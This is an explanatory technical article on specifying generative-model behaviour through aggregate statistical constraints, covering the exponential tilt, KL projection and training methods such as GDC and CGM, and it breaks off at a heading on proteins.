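# Can aggregate statistical constraints specify desired model behaviour without per-example supervision?

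## What is an aggregate constraint, and how does it differ from a label or a reward?

A generative model produces text, images or other data by sampling from a probability distribution. A language model, for example, can continue the same opening words in many different ways, some far more likely than others. Developers usually shape such a model by judging individual outputs. They train it on correct answers, or have people or software score what it produces. An aggregate constraint is instead a requirement on an average over all the model's outputs, and a developer can state one without marking any single output as right or wrong.

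The standard example comes from *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman, 2020). The researchers used a version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, that had been trained on Wikipedia biographies. Only 7.4% of the texts it generated were about women, and they wanted half. A biography of a male footballer is perfectly acceptable, so the problem was the proportion of women across all the texts, not the content of any single one.

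### The terms, in a model with four outputs

Suppose a model can write only four biographies. The table gives its probabilities, along with two alternative distributions over the same texts.

| Text | Base model | Distribution A | Distribution B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A woman, scientist | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| A woman, athlete | 0.08 | 0.40 | 0 |
| A man, scientist | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0 |
| A man, athlete | 0.72 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

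The base model is the trained model before anyone imposes a constraint. A feature h(x) is a number computed from an output x. In this example, it is 1 if the text is about a woman and 0 if not. The average of the feature, E[h(x)], weights each output's number by the output's probability, so for the base model it is 0.02 + 0.08 = 0.10. Because h(x) is always 0 or 1, this average means that 10% of the model's outputs are about women. The target h* is the value the average has to reach, say 0.5, and the constraint is the equation E[h(x)] = h*. *Calibrating Generative Models to Distributional Constraints* (Smith, Diamant and Trippe, 2025) uses the same equation and calls a model "calibrated" when it holds.

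The feasible set contains every distribution that satisfies the equation, including both A and B. In A, one woman in five is a scientist, the same proportion as in the base model, whereas in B every woman is a scientist and every man is an athlete.

The KL divergence measures how far each distribution is from the base model. For a distribution p, it is the average, over x drawn from p, of the logarithm of the ratio of p(x) to the base model's probability of x. It is zero when the two distributions are identical, and its unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural. Distribution A is 0.51 nats from the base model and B is 1.43. Khalifa et al. and Smith et al. both look for the feasible distribution with the smallest divergence. In this example that is A, an exponential tilt of the base model, which means that the base model's probabilities are multiplied by exp(α·h(x)) and rescaled to sum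 to one.

A feature can take values other than 0 and 1, such as the length of a text or the score that a classifier gives it. Several features together can describe the shape of a distribution as well as its centre. Smith and colleagues wanted a protein-design model to produce helices and strands, the two main kinds of local folding, in the mixtures found in nature. They wrote up to 99 features, each equal to 1 if a protein's helix share and strand share both fell below a given pair of cutoffs. The averages of these features describe the joint distribution, and the target values come from natural proteins.

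A requirement on every individual output, called a pointwise constraint, fits the same notation as a limiting case. "Every text is about a scientist" means a feature that is 1 for scientists and 0 otherwise, with a target average of 1. The average reaches 1 only if every text the model can write has the value 1, so one athlete's biography breaks the requirement. In a plain-language account of their method, Elsahar, Dymetman and Khalifa (2021) combine a pointwise constraint with an aggregate one by requiring that all biographies be about scientists and half be about women. In the four-text model, exactly one distribution meets both demands, with probability 0.5 on each scientist. A real model can write countless different biographies of women scientists, so many distributions meet both demands.

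### Labels, scores and statements about a population

A label pairs one input with its correct output, for example by marking a word as a verb or a photograph as showing a fox. A score rates an output without supplying a better one. In reinforcement learning the score is the reward, and training raises its average. Labels and scores are both per-example supervision, because somebody or something has to judge individual cases. An aggregate constraint, such as "half are about women", applies to a set of outputs as a whole and not to any one of them.

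A fixed reward for each output cannot replace an aggregate constraint such as "half of the biographies are about women". Let s be the share of biographies about women, and let the reward be r₁ for a woman's biography and r₂ for a man's. The average reward is s·r₁ + (1 − s)·r₂, which is a straight line in s. If r₁ is larger, the average is highest when every biography is about a woman. If the two are equal, every share is equally good, including the original 7.4%. No choice of r₁ and r₂ makes one half the unique best share. Elsahar and colleagues likewise point out that, in practice, methods that control each sample separately can only impose a property on all outputs, which replaces one bias with another.

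Khalifa and colleagues call techniques that maximise individual rewards "incapable" of enforcing conditions on the whole set of outputs. That is true of a fixed reward on its own, but not once training also penalises the model's KL divergence from the base model, because the penalty makes the objective a curve instead of a straight line, and the curve can peak at one half. One of Smith and colleagues' two methods uses such a penalty and computes the reward from the target value and samples from the base model. The reward for a woman's biography is then chosen to reach the target, and doesn't mean that anyone judged the biography better than a man's.

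A biased coin shows the difference more clearly. Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, asked language models to draw from distributions described in the prompt. For a coin that should land heads 0.5% of the time, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, gave heads a probability of 67.8%. The model could interpret such requests, correctly naming the distribution and its parameters for five of the six common families tested. But "heads" and "tails" are both valid answers to the prompt, so a grader who sees only one flip cannot mark either wrong.

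### One average for each prompt

Most language models respond to prompts, so each defines a family of distributions, one per prompt. An aggregate constraint can apply to all of these distributions together or to each one separately. Applying it separately gives the conditional form, E[h(x) | c] = h*(c), where c is the prompt and the target h*(c) may change with it.

A model can satisfy one version and violate the other. Suppose half the prompts ask for a story about a lawyer and half for one about a nurse, and the model makes every lawyer a man and every nurse a woman. The share of women is then 50% overall, but 0% for the lawyer prompt and 100% for the nurse prompt.

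Smith and colleagues used the conditional form on children's stories written by Gemma-2-9B-IT, Google's nine-billion-parameter model. When the story began with a lawyer, 18% of the lawyers were women, compared with 41% of American attorneys in 2024. Their feature was −1 for a male character, 1 for a female character and 0 if the text left the character's sex unclear. They set the target average at 0 for every profession, so the target for lawyers was parity rather than the real 41%. The average can be 0 because men and women appear equally often or because the stories never reveal the character's sex.

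A model can meet a requirement on an average even when many of its individual answers do not. In *Posterior Regularization for Structured Latent Variable Models*, Ganchev, Graça and colleagues (2010) wanted a program that labels words by part of speech, and they wanted it to find at least one verb in each sentence. They required the average number of verbs to be at least one, taken over the possible labellings of the sentence and weighted by the probability the program gives each. A program that gives probability one half to a labelling with two verbs and one half to a labelling with none meets this requirement, even though it finds no verb half the time. Ganchev and colleagues accepted this because a strict rule would have broken the simple structure that made their model quick to compute.

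Pointwise constraints can also be conditional, meaning that whether an output satisfies them depends on the prompt. *Controlling Conditional Language Models without Catastrophic Forgetting* (Korbak, Elsahar and colleagues, 2021) defines a separate target distribution for each prompt. For news summaries, the target contains only summaries with at least four named people, places or organisations, all of which must occur in the source article.

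*Every Sample Counts* (Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro, 2026) uses "pointwise" in a different sense, for requirements that must hold on every input, such as keeping the probability of a refusal above a threshold for each unsafe prompt. This is a conditional constraint with an inequality, because it bounds a probability and leaves any single reply free to vary. The paper contrasts it with the usual practice of averaging over prompts, where good results on easy or common prompts can offset bad ones elsewhere.

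### Why state an average?

The oldest reason to use aggregate constraints is to save labelling effort. Mann and McCallum (2010), in *Generalized Expectation Criteria for Semi-Supervised Learning with Weakly Labeled Data*, point out that someone who builds a part-of-speech program already knows that nouns are common and conjunctions much rarer. Labelling thousands of words by hand is an indirect way to give the program that information. They cite a user study in which people spent equal time either labelling examples or saying which features go with which class, and labelling features produced better classifiers.

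Sometimes individual answers exist but nobody outside the original study can see them. Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, where they trained Chiron, a language model meant to simulate the participants in social science experiments. Researchers seldom release participants' raw answers, but they do publish means, standard deviations and effect sizes. For 63 training studies, Ye and colleagues created groups of virtual respondents whose answers match the published figures, and trained the model on those answers. This is a mixed case, because the information about the experiments' results is aggregate but reaches the model as individual synthetic examples.

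Other aims cannot be stated for a single output. Smith and colleagues found that an image model asked for wildlife drew lions about 36% of the time, and foxes and wolves together less than 7%. Each lion may be well drawn, so the imbalance shows only across many images. The same is true of diversity in text. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) follows the open language model Olmo 3 through post-training, the stage that makes a raw model helpful and obedient, and separates the loss of variety due to fewer wrong answers from the narrowing among correct ones. A grader who checks answers one at a time would approve of the drop in wrong answers but could not detect that the correct ones had become less varied.

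### From physics to language models

In 1957 the physicist Edwin Jaynes proposed that someone who knows only certain averages of a system should adopt the distribution with the greatest entropy, because it assumes the least beyond those averages. Between 2007 and 2010 language-processing researchers, including Mann and McCallum and Ganchev's group, used averages to train models. A person specifies what the labels should look like overall, and the program fits them to unlabelled text. Khalifa and colleagues applied the idea to pretrained language models in 2020. They replaced the uniform distribution in Jaynes's principle with the pretrained model, so the method finds the distribution that meets the constraints while changing that model the least. Korbak and colleagues extended the method to prompts a year later. Calibration work from 2025 and 2026 extends it to image and protein models and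 to hundreds of constraints at once, while Arabi and colleagues train models to reproduce whole distributions over short lists of outcomes.

### Three meanings of "specify"

Whether aggregate constraints can specify behaviour depends on what "specify" means. In the weakest sense, it means fixing the stated statistic. If the constraint is 50% women, any model that meets it has that proportion by definition. In practice, training may not reach the target, and the feature may not measure what its name suggests.

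A stronger meaning is to fix the whole output distribution. For a coin the two meanings coincide, because the share of heads determines the share of tails. A model with n possible outputs has n − 1 probabilities free to vary, and each equation removes at most one of them. The four-text model starts with three and has two left after the constraint on women, so A and B can both satisfy it. A vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces allows about 10⁴⁷ strings of ten pieces, so a few hundred constraints remove only a tiny fraction of the free probabilities. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that many calibrated models may exist, so they need a rule for choosing among them.

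The most demanding meaning of "specify" is to fix the right response to each input, which labels do directly. Mann and McCallum found that a classifier can satisfy an aggregate constraint without doing this. They gave a classifier the share of examples in each class, for instance 50%, 35% and 15%. Training occasionally produced a classifier that assigned those same three probabilities to every example. Its average predictions matched the constraint exactly, but it gave every example the first label because that class was always the most likely. On data with those proportions, such a classifier is right half the time without distinguishing between any of the examples. Mann and McCallum addressed this by sharpening the predicted probabilities, so that the classifier had to favour one class clearly for each example.

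A generator trained only on single samples can fail in the opposite way, producing believable people in the wrong proportions. *SemaPop* (2026), a method for generating synthetic populations, therefore includes a separate term for population-level shares. In *BehaviorBench* (2026), a benchmark of behavioural science tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT 5.6 Sol ranked third and fourth at the individual level but ninth and eleventh at matching the distribution of human responses. Centaur-70B, a model built for behavioural prediction, ranked second on distributions but eighteenth on individuals. These ranks don't show how large the differences are.

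## Which single model do the constraints select?

A model can meet a target of 50% women in ways that no developer would accept. It could choose at random between just two biographies, one of a woman and one of a man, or it could write good biographies of women half the time and gibberish the rest. Both models satisfy the constraint exactly, but choosing the distribution closest to the base model, among those that satisfy the constraint, excludes them.

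In *I-Divergence Geometry of Probability Distributions and Minimization Problems*, Csiszár (1975) called this closest distribution the I-projection. KL divergence behaves in many ways like squared distance, so finding the closest feasible distribution is like dropping a perpendicular from a point onto a plane.

The rule strongly disfavours repetition. Suppose the base model gives each of the two repeated biographies a probability of e⁻¹⁰⁰, which is plausible for a forty-word text. The model that writes only those two is then about 99 nats from the base model, while the closest model with 50% women is 0.65 nats away.

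### Deriving the exponential tilt

Write p₀(x) for the base model's probability of a text x, and p(x) for the new model's. The task is to minimise

D(p‖p₀) = Σ p(x) ln[p(x)/p₀(x)]

while keeping Σ p(x)h(x) = h* and Σ p(x) = 1, where each sum runs over all possible texts. The method of Lagrange multipliers subtracts each constraint, times an unknown number, from the quantity to minimise, and then sets the derivative to zero. With α as the multiplier for the target and μ as the multiplier for the total probability, the derivative with respect to p(x) gives

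ln[p(x)/p₀(x)] + 1 − αh(x) − μ = 0.

Rearranged, this is p(x) = p₀(x) · exp(αh(x)) · exp(μ − 1). The last factor is the same for every text and only makes the probabilities sum to one. Writing it as 1/Z(α) gives the exponential tilt:

p*(x) = p₀(x) exp(αh(x)) / Z(α), with Z(α) = Σ p₀(x) exp(αh(x)).

With several features, αh(x) becomes α₁h₁(x) + α₂h₂(x) + …, with one coefficient per constraint. *The Boltzmann structure of sampling* (2026) derives the same form for linear constraints in general.

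A zero derivative only identifies a candidate. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, proves that the candidate is the minimum without using calculus. Take any feasible distribution q. The logarithm of p*(x)/p₀(x) is αh(x) − ln Z(α), and the average of h(x) under q is h*, so

D(q‖p₀) − D(q‖p*) = αh* − ln Z(α).

The right-hand side doesn't depend on q. Setting q equal to p* shows that it equals D(p*‖p₀), and therefore

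D(q‖p₀) = D(q‖p*) + D(p*‖p₀).

This is the Pythagorean identity, with divergences in place of squared lengths. D(q‖p*) is positive unless q and p* are the same distribution, so every other feasible distribution is farther from the base model than p* is. In the four-text example, B is 0.92 nats from A and A is 0.51 nats from the base model, which add up to B's divergence of 1.43 nats from the base model.

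Csiszár proved uniqueness differently. Any mixture of two feasible distributions is also feasible, and KL divergence is strictly convex, so if two distributions tied for closest, their midpoint would be even closer. He also constructed a case with infinitely many constraints in which the identity fails, but it always holds for a finite number of constraints.

### Does a solution exist, and what is α?

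The proof assumes that some α gives the target average. Smith and colleagues show that, under a mild technical condition, such an α exists when the target lies strictly inside the range of averages that reweighting the base model's outputs can produce. If the base model writes biographies of both women and men, however rarely, any target share of women strictly between 0% and 100% qualifies. When there are several targets, they must also be compatible with each other. For example, no model can write 50% of its biographies about women and 60% about women scientists.

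Searching directly for p* would mean adjusting one probability for every possible text. The dual problem has only one unknown per constraint. It asks for the α that maximises

g(α) = αh* − ln Z(α).

The slope of g at α is the target minus the tilted model's current average, so g rises while the average is too low and falls once it is too high. The curvature of g is minus the variance of the feature, so it is never positive. This makes g concave, and an optimiser can't get stuck on a lower peak. Dymetman also shows that the height of the peak equals D(p*‖p₀), which measures in nats how far the constraint moves the model from p₀. In practice nobody can sum over every text, so Z(α) has to be estimated from samples. If two features are copies of each other, many pairs of coefficients reach the same peak, but they all give the same distribution.

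### From 7.4% to 50%

For the biographies, the feature is 1 for the 7.4% of texts about women and 0 for the other 92.6%. That makes Z(α) = 0.926 + 0.074e^α, and the tilted model's share of women is 0.074e^α/Z(α). The share is one half when 0.074e^α = 0.926, so

α = ln(0.926/0.074) ≈ 2.53.

Z is then 1.852. Each woman's biography becomes 6.76 times as likely as before, and each man's 0.54 times as likely. Each group now makes up half the outputs, so the divergence per biography (not per word) is ½ ln 6.76 + ½ ln 0.54, or about 0.65 nats. The table shows the results for other values of α.

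| α | Share of women | Divergence from base model (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.4% | 0 |
| 1 | 17.8% | 0.06 |
| 2 | 37.1% | 0.36 |
| 2.53 | 50% | 0.65 |
| 3 | 61.6% | 0.97 |
| 5 | 92.2% | 2.13 |
| 10 | 99.94% | 2.60 |

The coefficient α is also the rate at which the selected model's KL divergence from the original model grows as the target rises. Raising the target from 50% to 51% adds roughly 0.025 nats, while raising it from 10% to 11% would add about a seventh of that.

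### Features that nobody constrained

Two texts with the same value of h(x) get the same multiplier, so their relative probabilities are the same as in the base model. Sampling from the selected model is therefore like flipping a fair coin to choose between a biography of a woman and a biography of a man, then sampling from the base model's distribution over biographies of that kind.

Suppose 30% of the base model's biographies of women and 8% of its biographies of men are about artists. The constraint raises the share of women from 7.4% to 50% but leaves those two percentages unchanged. The overall share of artists then roughly doubles, from 0.074 × 30% + 0.926 × 8%, or about 9.6%, to 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 8%, or 19%, although the developer asked only for more women. This increase equals the change in the share of women (42.6 percentage points) times the difference in the share of artists between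 the two groups (22 points), which gives about 9.4 points. If a trait is equally common in both groups, its overall share doesn't change.

The developer can add a second constraint that keeps the overall share of artists at 9.6%. The closest model then has artists in 15.6% of women's biographies and 3.6% of men's, about half the original shares. The side effect now falls on the group shares instead of the overall share. Either the overall share or the group shares must change, because once the groups are equal in size, the overall share is the average of the two group shares.

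Adding the second constraint raises the divergence only slightly, from 0.65 to 0.68 nats. Khalifa and colleagues show that constraints can be added in stages, because projecting the base model onto the first constraint and then projecting the result onto both gives the same distribution as projecting the base model directly onto both.

### Turning the constraint into a reward

The straight-line argument against a fixed reward applies to the whole distribution as well as to the share of women. The expected reward Σ p(x)r(x) is linear in the probabilities, so it is highest when all the probability is on the highest-scoring texts. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) call this "distribution collapse" in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, and point out that it would happen even with a perfect reward function and perfect exploration, since putting any probability on a lower-scoring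 text lowers the average.

Khalifa and colleagues encountered the problem in an experiment on very positive text. They first computed the target distribution, then trained one model using the target's unnormalised probability as the reward. That model wrote the same sentence, thanking readers for supporting journalism, in all 10,000 samples. The target distribution was varied, but maximising its probability produced only the single most likely text.

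Subtracting a KL penalty changes the optimum. For a reward r(x) and a penalty strength β, the objective can be rewritten as

E[r(x)] − βD(p‖p₀) = β ln Z − βD(p‖p*),

where p* is proportional to p₀(x) exp(r(x)/β). The first term on the right is a constant, so maximising the penalised reward is the same as minimising the divergence from p*. *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2022) describes the result as matching a distribution that the reward and penalty define implicitly. It is an exponential tilt, and it equals the constrained solution when r(x)/β = αh(x).

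If the reward is 1 for a biography of a woman and 0 for a biography of a man, a penalty strength β of 1/2.53, or about 0.40, gives 50% women. A penalty of 1 gives 17.8% and a penalty of 0.1 gives 99.94%. The table above covers other values, with α replaced by 1/β. The developer still has to find the value that produces the intended share.

The constraint has now become a score for individual texts, +2.53 for a biography of a woman and 0 for a biography of a man, with a penalty strength of 1. The score for a biography of a woman depends on how many of the base model's biographies are about women. If 30% were, the score would be 0.85. At 50% it would be zero, and at 60% it would be −0.41. Applying a score of 2.53 to the 30% model would raise its share to 84%, well above the 50% target. The constraint "half are about women" can therefore be reused with another model, but the reward would generally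 have to be recalculated.

The equivalence concerns the best possible result, which training may not reach. In the experiment on positive text, Khalifa and colleagues also trained a model with the ordinary reward and a KL penalty, and it wrote the sentence about journalism 4,418 times in 10,000 samples. An exact tilt would have kept the relative frequencies of the base model's positive texts, so the repetition came from the training, not the objective. Korbak and colleagues recommend distinguishing between choosing the wrong target distribution and approximating the right one badly.

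### Targets of 100% and impossible targets

As the target approaches 100%, α grows without limit. The selected distribution approaches the base model restricted to texts that meet the requirement, with their probabilities divided by their original total. For biographies of women, sampling from the base model and discarding every biography of a man would give the same distribution. Its KL divergence from the base model is −ln 0.074, or 2.60 nats. The divergence depends only on how rare the required property is, so requiring a word that appears in one GPT-2 text in a thousand, as "amazing" does, gives 6.9 nats.

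No finite α makes every biography about a woman, though α = 10 leaves only about six men in 10,000 biographies. Khalifa and colleagues handle the limit of infinite α by adding a factor that is zero for any text no feasible model can write. They also compare their approach with two kinds of reward training. Under a plain reward, every distribution that meets a pointwise constraint is equally good, including one that repeats a single sentence. With a KL penalty of fixed strength, the optimum always leaves some probability on texts that break the constraint.

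For targets that no model can meet, the exact problem has no solution. A softer version replaces the constraint with a penalty and minimises

(E[h(x)] − h*)² + λD(p‖p₀).

Smith and colleagues prove that the solution is again an exponential tilt, with a coefficient that falls short of the exact α. For the biographies, λ = 0.1 gives 39.5% women and λ = 0.01 gives 48.8%. When the target is feasible, the squared error alone is zero for every feasible model, but the solution approaches the closest one as λ shrinks towards zero.

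When the targets contradict each other, shrinking λ gives the smallest achievable total error. For example, a developer might ask for 50% of outputs to feature women and 60% to feature women scientists, which is impossible. Squared error is smallest when both shares are 55%, so every woman in the output is a scientist. The developer didn't ask for 55% in either case, and only the remaining error shows that the request was inconsistent.

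### Is the closest model the right one?

Jaynes justified the selected distribution as the one that assumes the least beyond the known averages, but which assumptions count as extra depends on the starting point. In the four-text example, his uniform starting point would give each biography a probability of 0.25, so half the women would be scientists. Distribution A keeps the base model's proportion of one in five. A uniform starting point would be useless for real text because almost all strings of words are nonsense. The method needs the base model to produce coherent language, but it also inherits the model's other tendencies.

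A second justification doesn't rely on any principle about ignorance. Suppose someone draws large batches of biographies from the base model and keeps only the batches in which half are about women. Csiszár, in *Information Theoretic Methods in Probability and Statistics*, explains Gibbs' conditioning principle: under mild conditions, individual outputs from the surviving batches behave almost like independent draws from the minimum-KL distribution. The closest model therefore describes how the base model's outputs would look if they met the target by chance. This would rarely happen. With 100 biographies, the chance of exactly 50 women is about 6 in 10³⁰. The chance of a batch resembling some other feasible distribution is smaller still, and the gap widens exponentially with the size of the batch.

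This is a good description of what a developer wants when the base model writes well about both groups and only the proportions are wrong, but a poor one when the writing itself is at fault. Suppose 5% of the base model's biographies of women invent a husband. At the original proportions, that error appears in 0.37% of all outputs. After the correction it appears in 2.5%, because every woman's biography, including the bad ones, has become 6.76 times as likely. The error rate within biographies of women is still 5%. A developer who knows about the problem can add a constraint to reduce it, but the method does not protect against faults that nobody thought to measure.

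The selected model also depends on the choice of divergence. In the four-text example, suppose we keep the constraint of 50% women but choose the distribution with the smallest sum of squared differences from the base model's probabilities. It gives 0.22 to the woman scientist, 0.28 to the woman athlete, 0 to the man scientist and 0.50 to the man athlete. The share of scientists rises from 20% to 44% among women and falls to zero among men. KL divergence avoids this because it depends on the ratios between probabilities, so a rare text doesn't lose all its probability just because it started with little.

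KL divergence shares uniqueness and the Pythagorean identity with other divergences, so these properties alone don't justify choosing it. *Relative α-Entropy Minimizers Subject to Linear Statistical Constraints* (2014) studies a family of alternatives with both properties (its α is not the tilt's coefficient). Under the same kind of constraints, minimizing these alternatives gives distributions with a power-law form instead of an exponential one. Smith and colleagues say they chose KL divergence because it is tractable for several classes of generative models.

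When the constraint sets a single share, such as the proportion of biographies that are about women, reversing the KL divergence so that it averages over the base model's outputs instead of the new model's selects the same model. Both directions multiply the probability of every woman's biography by one number and of every man's by another, and the target share determines both numbers. When the constraint sets the average of a feature such as length, the two directions select different models. The usual direction multiplies each text's probability by an exponential function of its length, while the reversed one divides it by a linear function of length. Both models have the required average length, but they produce different proportions of very short and very long texts.

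## How is a neural network made to meet the constraints, and how well does it work?

The exponential tilt adjusts the probabilities of complete texts. A language model cannot apply it directly, because the model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and computes each token's probability from its parameters. Training has to change those parameters until the model produces complete texts with roughly the tilted probabilities.

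Most methods train the network in a loop. The network generates a batch of samples, a program computes the feature for each one, and a training step makes some samples more likely and others less likely. They differ mainly in how they calculate the size of each change.

### Generation with Distributional Control

Khalifa and colleagues' method, Generation with Distributional Control (GDC), first finds the coefficient α and then trains the network towards the tilted distribution.

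To find α, Khalifa and colleagues draw many texts from the base model and compute the feature h(x) for each. They can then estimate the average for any α without generating new texts, by weighting each text by exp(α·h(x)), a method called self-normalised importance sampling. Suppose 74 of 1,000 sampled biographies are about women. With α = 2, each of those has a weight of 7.39 and each of the other 926 has a weight of 1, so the weighted share of women is 546.8/1,472.8, or 37.1%. An optimiser adjusts α until the squared error between the weighted average and the target falls below 0.01, which for a single constraint allows the average to be off by as much as ten percentage points.

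The estimate of α also varies by chance from sample to sample. Another sample of 1,000 might contain only 60 biographies of women. The estimate would be 2.75 instead of 2.53, and a network that matched that tilt perfectly would write 55.6% of its biographies about women. For a single yes/no feature, Smith and colleagues show that the variance of the estimate is about 1/(N·b·(1 − b)), where N is the number of samples and b is the share of the base model's outputs that have the feature. With 10,000 samples, the standard error of α is about 0.04 when b is 7.4%, but 0.32 when b is 0.1%.

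The second stage minimises the KL divergence of the tilted distribution from the network's distribution. GDC has no samples from the tilted distribution to train on in the ordinary way, so it draws samples from a substitute distribution, called the proposal, and weights each sample's effect on the parameters by the ratio of its probability under the tilted distribution to its probability under the proposal. At first the proposal is the base model, so each biography of a woman counts 12.5 times as much as a biography of a man. In a batch of 100, the seven or so biographies of women carry half of the total weight, which makes the updates noisy.

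GDC reduces the noise during training by replacing the proposal with a copy of the network whenever the network is closer to the target than the current proposal is. Biographies of women then appear more often in each batch, and the weights become more even. If the proposal matched the target exactly, all the weights would be equal and the procedure would amount to ordinary training on the network's own texts.

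### The GPT-2 results

The table gives the 2020 results for the GPT-2 biography model. For each row with two properties, Khalifa and colleagues imposed both constraints together in a single experiment. They also tested the four professions in the second row in a single experiment.

| Properties | Target | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 50% | 7.4% | 36.7% |
| Art / science / business / sports | 40% / 40% / 10% / 10% | 10.9% / 1.5% / 10.9% / 19.5% | 31.6% / 20.1% / 10.2% / 11.9% |
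| Women / sports | 50% / 100% | 7.4% / 17.5% | 31.9% / 92.9% |
| Women / art | 50% / 100% | 7.4% / 11.4% | 36.6% / 88.6% |
| Women / business | 50% / 100% | 7.4% / 10.1% | 37.7% / 82.4% |
| Women / science | 50% / 100% | 7.4% / 1.2% | 28.8% / 74.7% |

For the single constraint on women, the paper's text gives 35.6% and its table gives 36.7%. By either figure, training closed about two-thirds of the gap. An exact tilt would produce the same share with α just under 2, well short of the 2.53 needed to meet the constraint.

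Common properties were easier to adjust than rare ones. In the four-profession experiment, business and sports came within two points of their targets, while science rose from 1.5% to only half of its 40% target. Science was also the hardest profession to combine with the constraint on women. In the "scientists only" experiment, a quarter of the biographies were not about scientists.

Khalifa and colleagues also ran 17 experiments with pointwise constraints alone, such as requiring each text to include a given word or sound positive. When they stopped after 30,000 training steps, the average share of texts that met the constraint was below 100% but still rising. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty reached a slightly higher share but produced less varied text and was much less stable. The researchers consider the first stage, finding the target distribution, relatively simple, and see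 training a network to reproduce it as the main computational difficulty.

*Sampling from Discrete Energy-Based Models with Quality/Efficiency Trade-offs* (Eikema, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2021) addressed the remaining gap by discarding some generated texts. Its sampler draws a text from a proposal distribution and divides the text's target probability (before rescaling) by its proposal probability. It then divides that ratio by a number β, chosen by the user, and keeps the text with the resulting probability, or always if the result is above 1.

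If the original biography model is the proposal, the ratio is 12.5 for a woman's biography and 1 for a man's. With β = 12.5, the sampler keeps every biography of a woman and 8% of those of men. Exactly half of the surviving texts are about women, but the sampler discards 85% of the model's output. With β = 5, it discards 74%, but only 28.5% of the surviving texts are about women. With a better proposal, the sampler can discard less. If a network trained with GDC wrote 36% of its biographies about women and matched the target in every other way, discarding 28% of its output would be enough to reach 50%.

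Eikema and colleagues proved that the surviving texts approach the target distribution as β grows, and they can use the samples to estimate how much distance remains. One of their tests used the hardest case in the table, biographies of scientists in which half are about women. They could get as close to the target as they liked by discarding more texts. This method needs extra computation every time somebody generates a text, whereas training needs it only once.

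### A fixed reward or a changing one

Smith and colleagues developed two methods, together called CGM ("calibrating generative models"). Both work with any model that can generate samples and compute their probabilities, including many image and protein models. The feature can come from any program that returns a number, because training doesn't require calculating how a small change in the output would change the feature.

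Like GDC, CGM-reward first estimates α from the base model's samples. It then trains the network with the reward α·h(x) and a KL penalty, which minimises the KL divergence of the network from the tilted distribution. GDC minimises the divergence in the opposite direction, which heavily penalises a network that almost never generates texts common under the tilted distribution, whereas CGM-reward's direction penalises generating texts that are improbable under it. A network that matched the tilted distribution exactly would minimise both divergences, so the choice of direction matters only when the match is imperfect.

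CGM-relax skips the estimation of α. It minimises the squared error in the average plus λ times the KL divergence from the base model, the soft version of the problem introduced earlier. Smith and colleagues show that each training step has the same effect as a step with a KL penalty and a reward coefficient of

α = (2/λ) · (h* − current average).

The reward is therefore large when the model is far from the target and shrinks as the gap closes. For the biographies with λ = 0.1, the coefficient starts at 20 × (0.5 − 0.074), or 8.5, and falls to 2.1 by the time the share of women reaches 39.5%. A coefficient of 2.1 is just enough to hold the share there, so an ideal training run stops 10.5 points short of the target. A smaller λ leaves a smaller gap but makes training harder, because the reward changes more sharply with the average.

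The squared error also needs a correction. A batch's average differs by chance from the model's true average, and squaring makes these differences positive, so they don't cancel out. If the feature has variance v, a batch of M samples adds v/M to the penalty on average, even when the model meets the target exactly. Training could reduce this extra penalty by making the outputs more alike. For example, with a target of 80% and batches of ten, the uncorrected penalty would be smallest on average when the model's true average was 83.3%. Smith and colleagues subtract an estimate of v/M, computed from the same batch, so that the penalty is correct on average.

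A primal-dual method can remove the gap that CGM-relax leaves. It alternates between training the network and adding a multiple of the current gap to the coefficient. The coefficient keeps growing while the share of women is too low, and it can stay at 2.53 once the gap is zero. In CGM-relax, the reward would be zero if the gap were zero.

Khalafi, Hounie, Ding and Ribeiro published a method of this kind for fine-tuning diffusion models, which generate images and other data by removing random noise in small steps. According to Smith and colleagues, the method's tests involved at most four constraints. In an earlier paper (2024), Khalafi, Ding and Ribeiro constrained entire distributions instead of averages. *Primal-Dual Flow Matching for Sample-Wise Constrained Generation* (2026) also uses a primal-dual approach, but for pointwise constraints, which require each sample to fall within a permitted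 set.

### Rare features and many constraints

Smith and colleagues first tested their methods on small diffusion models for which they could calculate the exact solution. In the simplest case, the outputs were single numbers in two separate clusters of equal size, and the target was to have 80% in the right-hand cluster. Both CGM methods met this target accurately when λ was small enough or α was estimated from enough samples.

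They then made the right-hand cluster rare and tried to halve its probability. With batches of 100 samples, both methods removed about 80–90% of the error when the cluster made up one output in 100, and about 50% when it made up one in 1,000. The second result surprised the researchers, because only about one batch in ten would contain an example from the rare cluster. Performance got worse for even rarer clusters, though they suspect that larger batches would help.

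A second experiment raised the rare cluster's share to 80% of outputs instead of halving it. This worked for clusters as rare as one in 1,000, even though it moved the model about 5 nats from its starting point. One likely reason is that the task gets easier as the cluster grows, because more examples of it appear in every batch. Below one in 1,000, some runs of CGM-relax nearly reached the exact solution while others never moved, depending on whether enough rare examples appeared by chance. CGM-reward did not move at all.

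The two methods differed more clearly in how many constraints they could handle. Smith and colleagues used models with varying numbers of independent yes/no features. Each feature equalled 1 in half of the base model's outputs, and the target was to raise this to 80% for every feature. CGM-reward must find weights for its 100,000 base-model samples that bring every average to 80%, which is impossible unless at least one sample has the value 1 for 80% or more of its features. About 70 of the samples are expected to meet this condition with 30 features, but only about one with 50. In the experiments, the estimation step usually had no solution when there were more than 30 constraints.

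CGM-relax doesn't have this problem, because a modest improvement in one step produces better samples for the next. It removed most of the error with as many as 1,000 constraints, using batches of 10,000 samples. It also moved farther from the base model than the exact solution required, and the excess grew in proportion to the number of constraints. CGM-relax performed better even when Smith and colleagues gave CGM-reward the exact coefficients, so estimating α was not CGM-reward's only difficulty.

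They also tested their own primal-dual version. It did better than CGM-relax at halving very rare clusters, worse at raising them to 80%, and about the same with many constraints. They prefer CGM-relax because the primal-dual version requires another setting, the number of training steps between coefficient updates. CGM-relax still needs a search over λ values, so they recommend trying CGM-reward first when computing time is short.

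### Proteins

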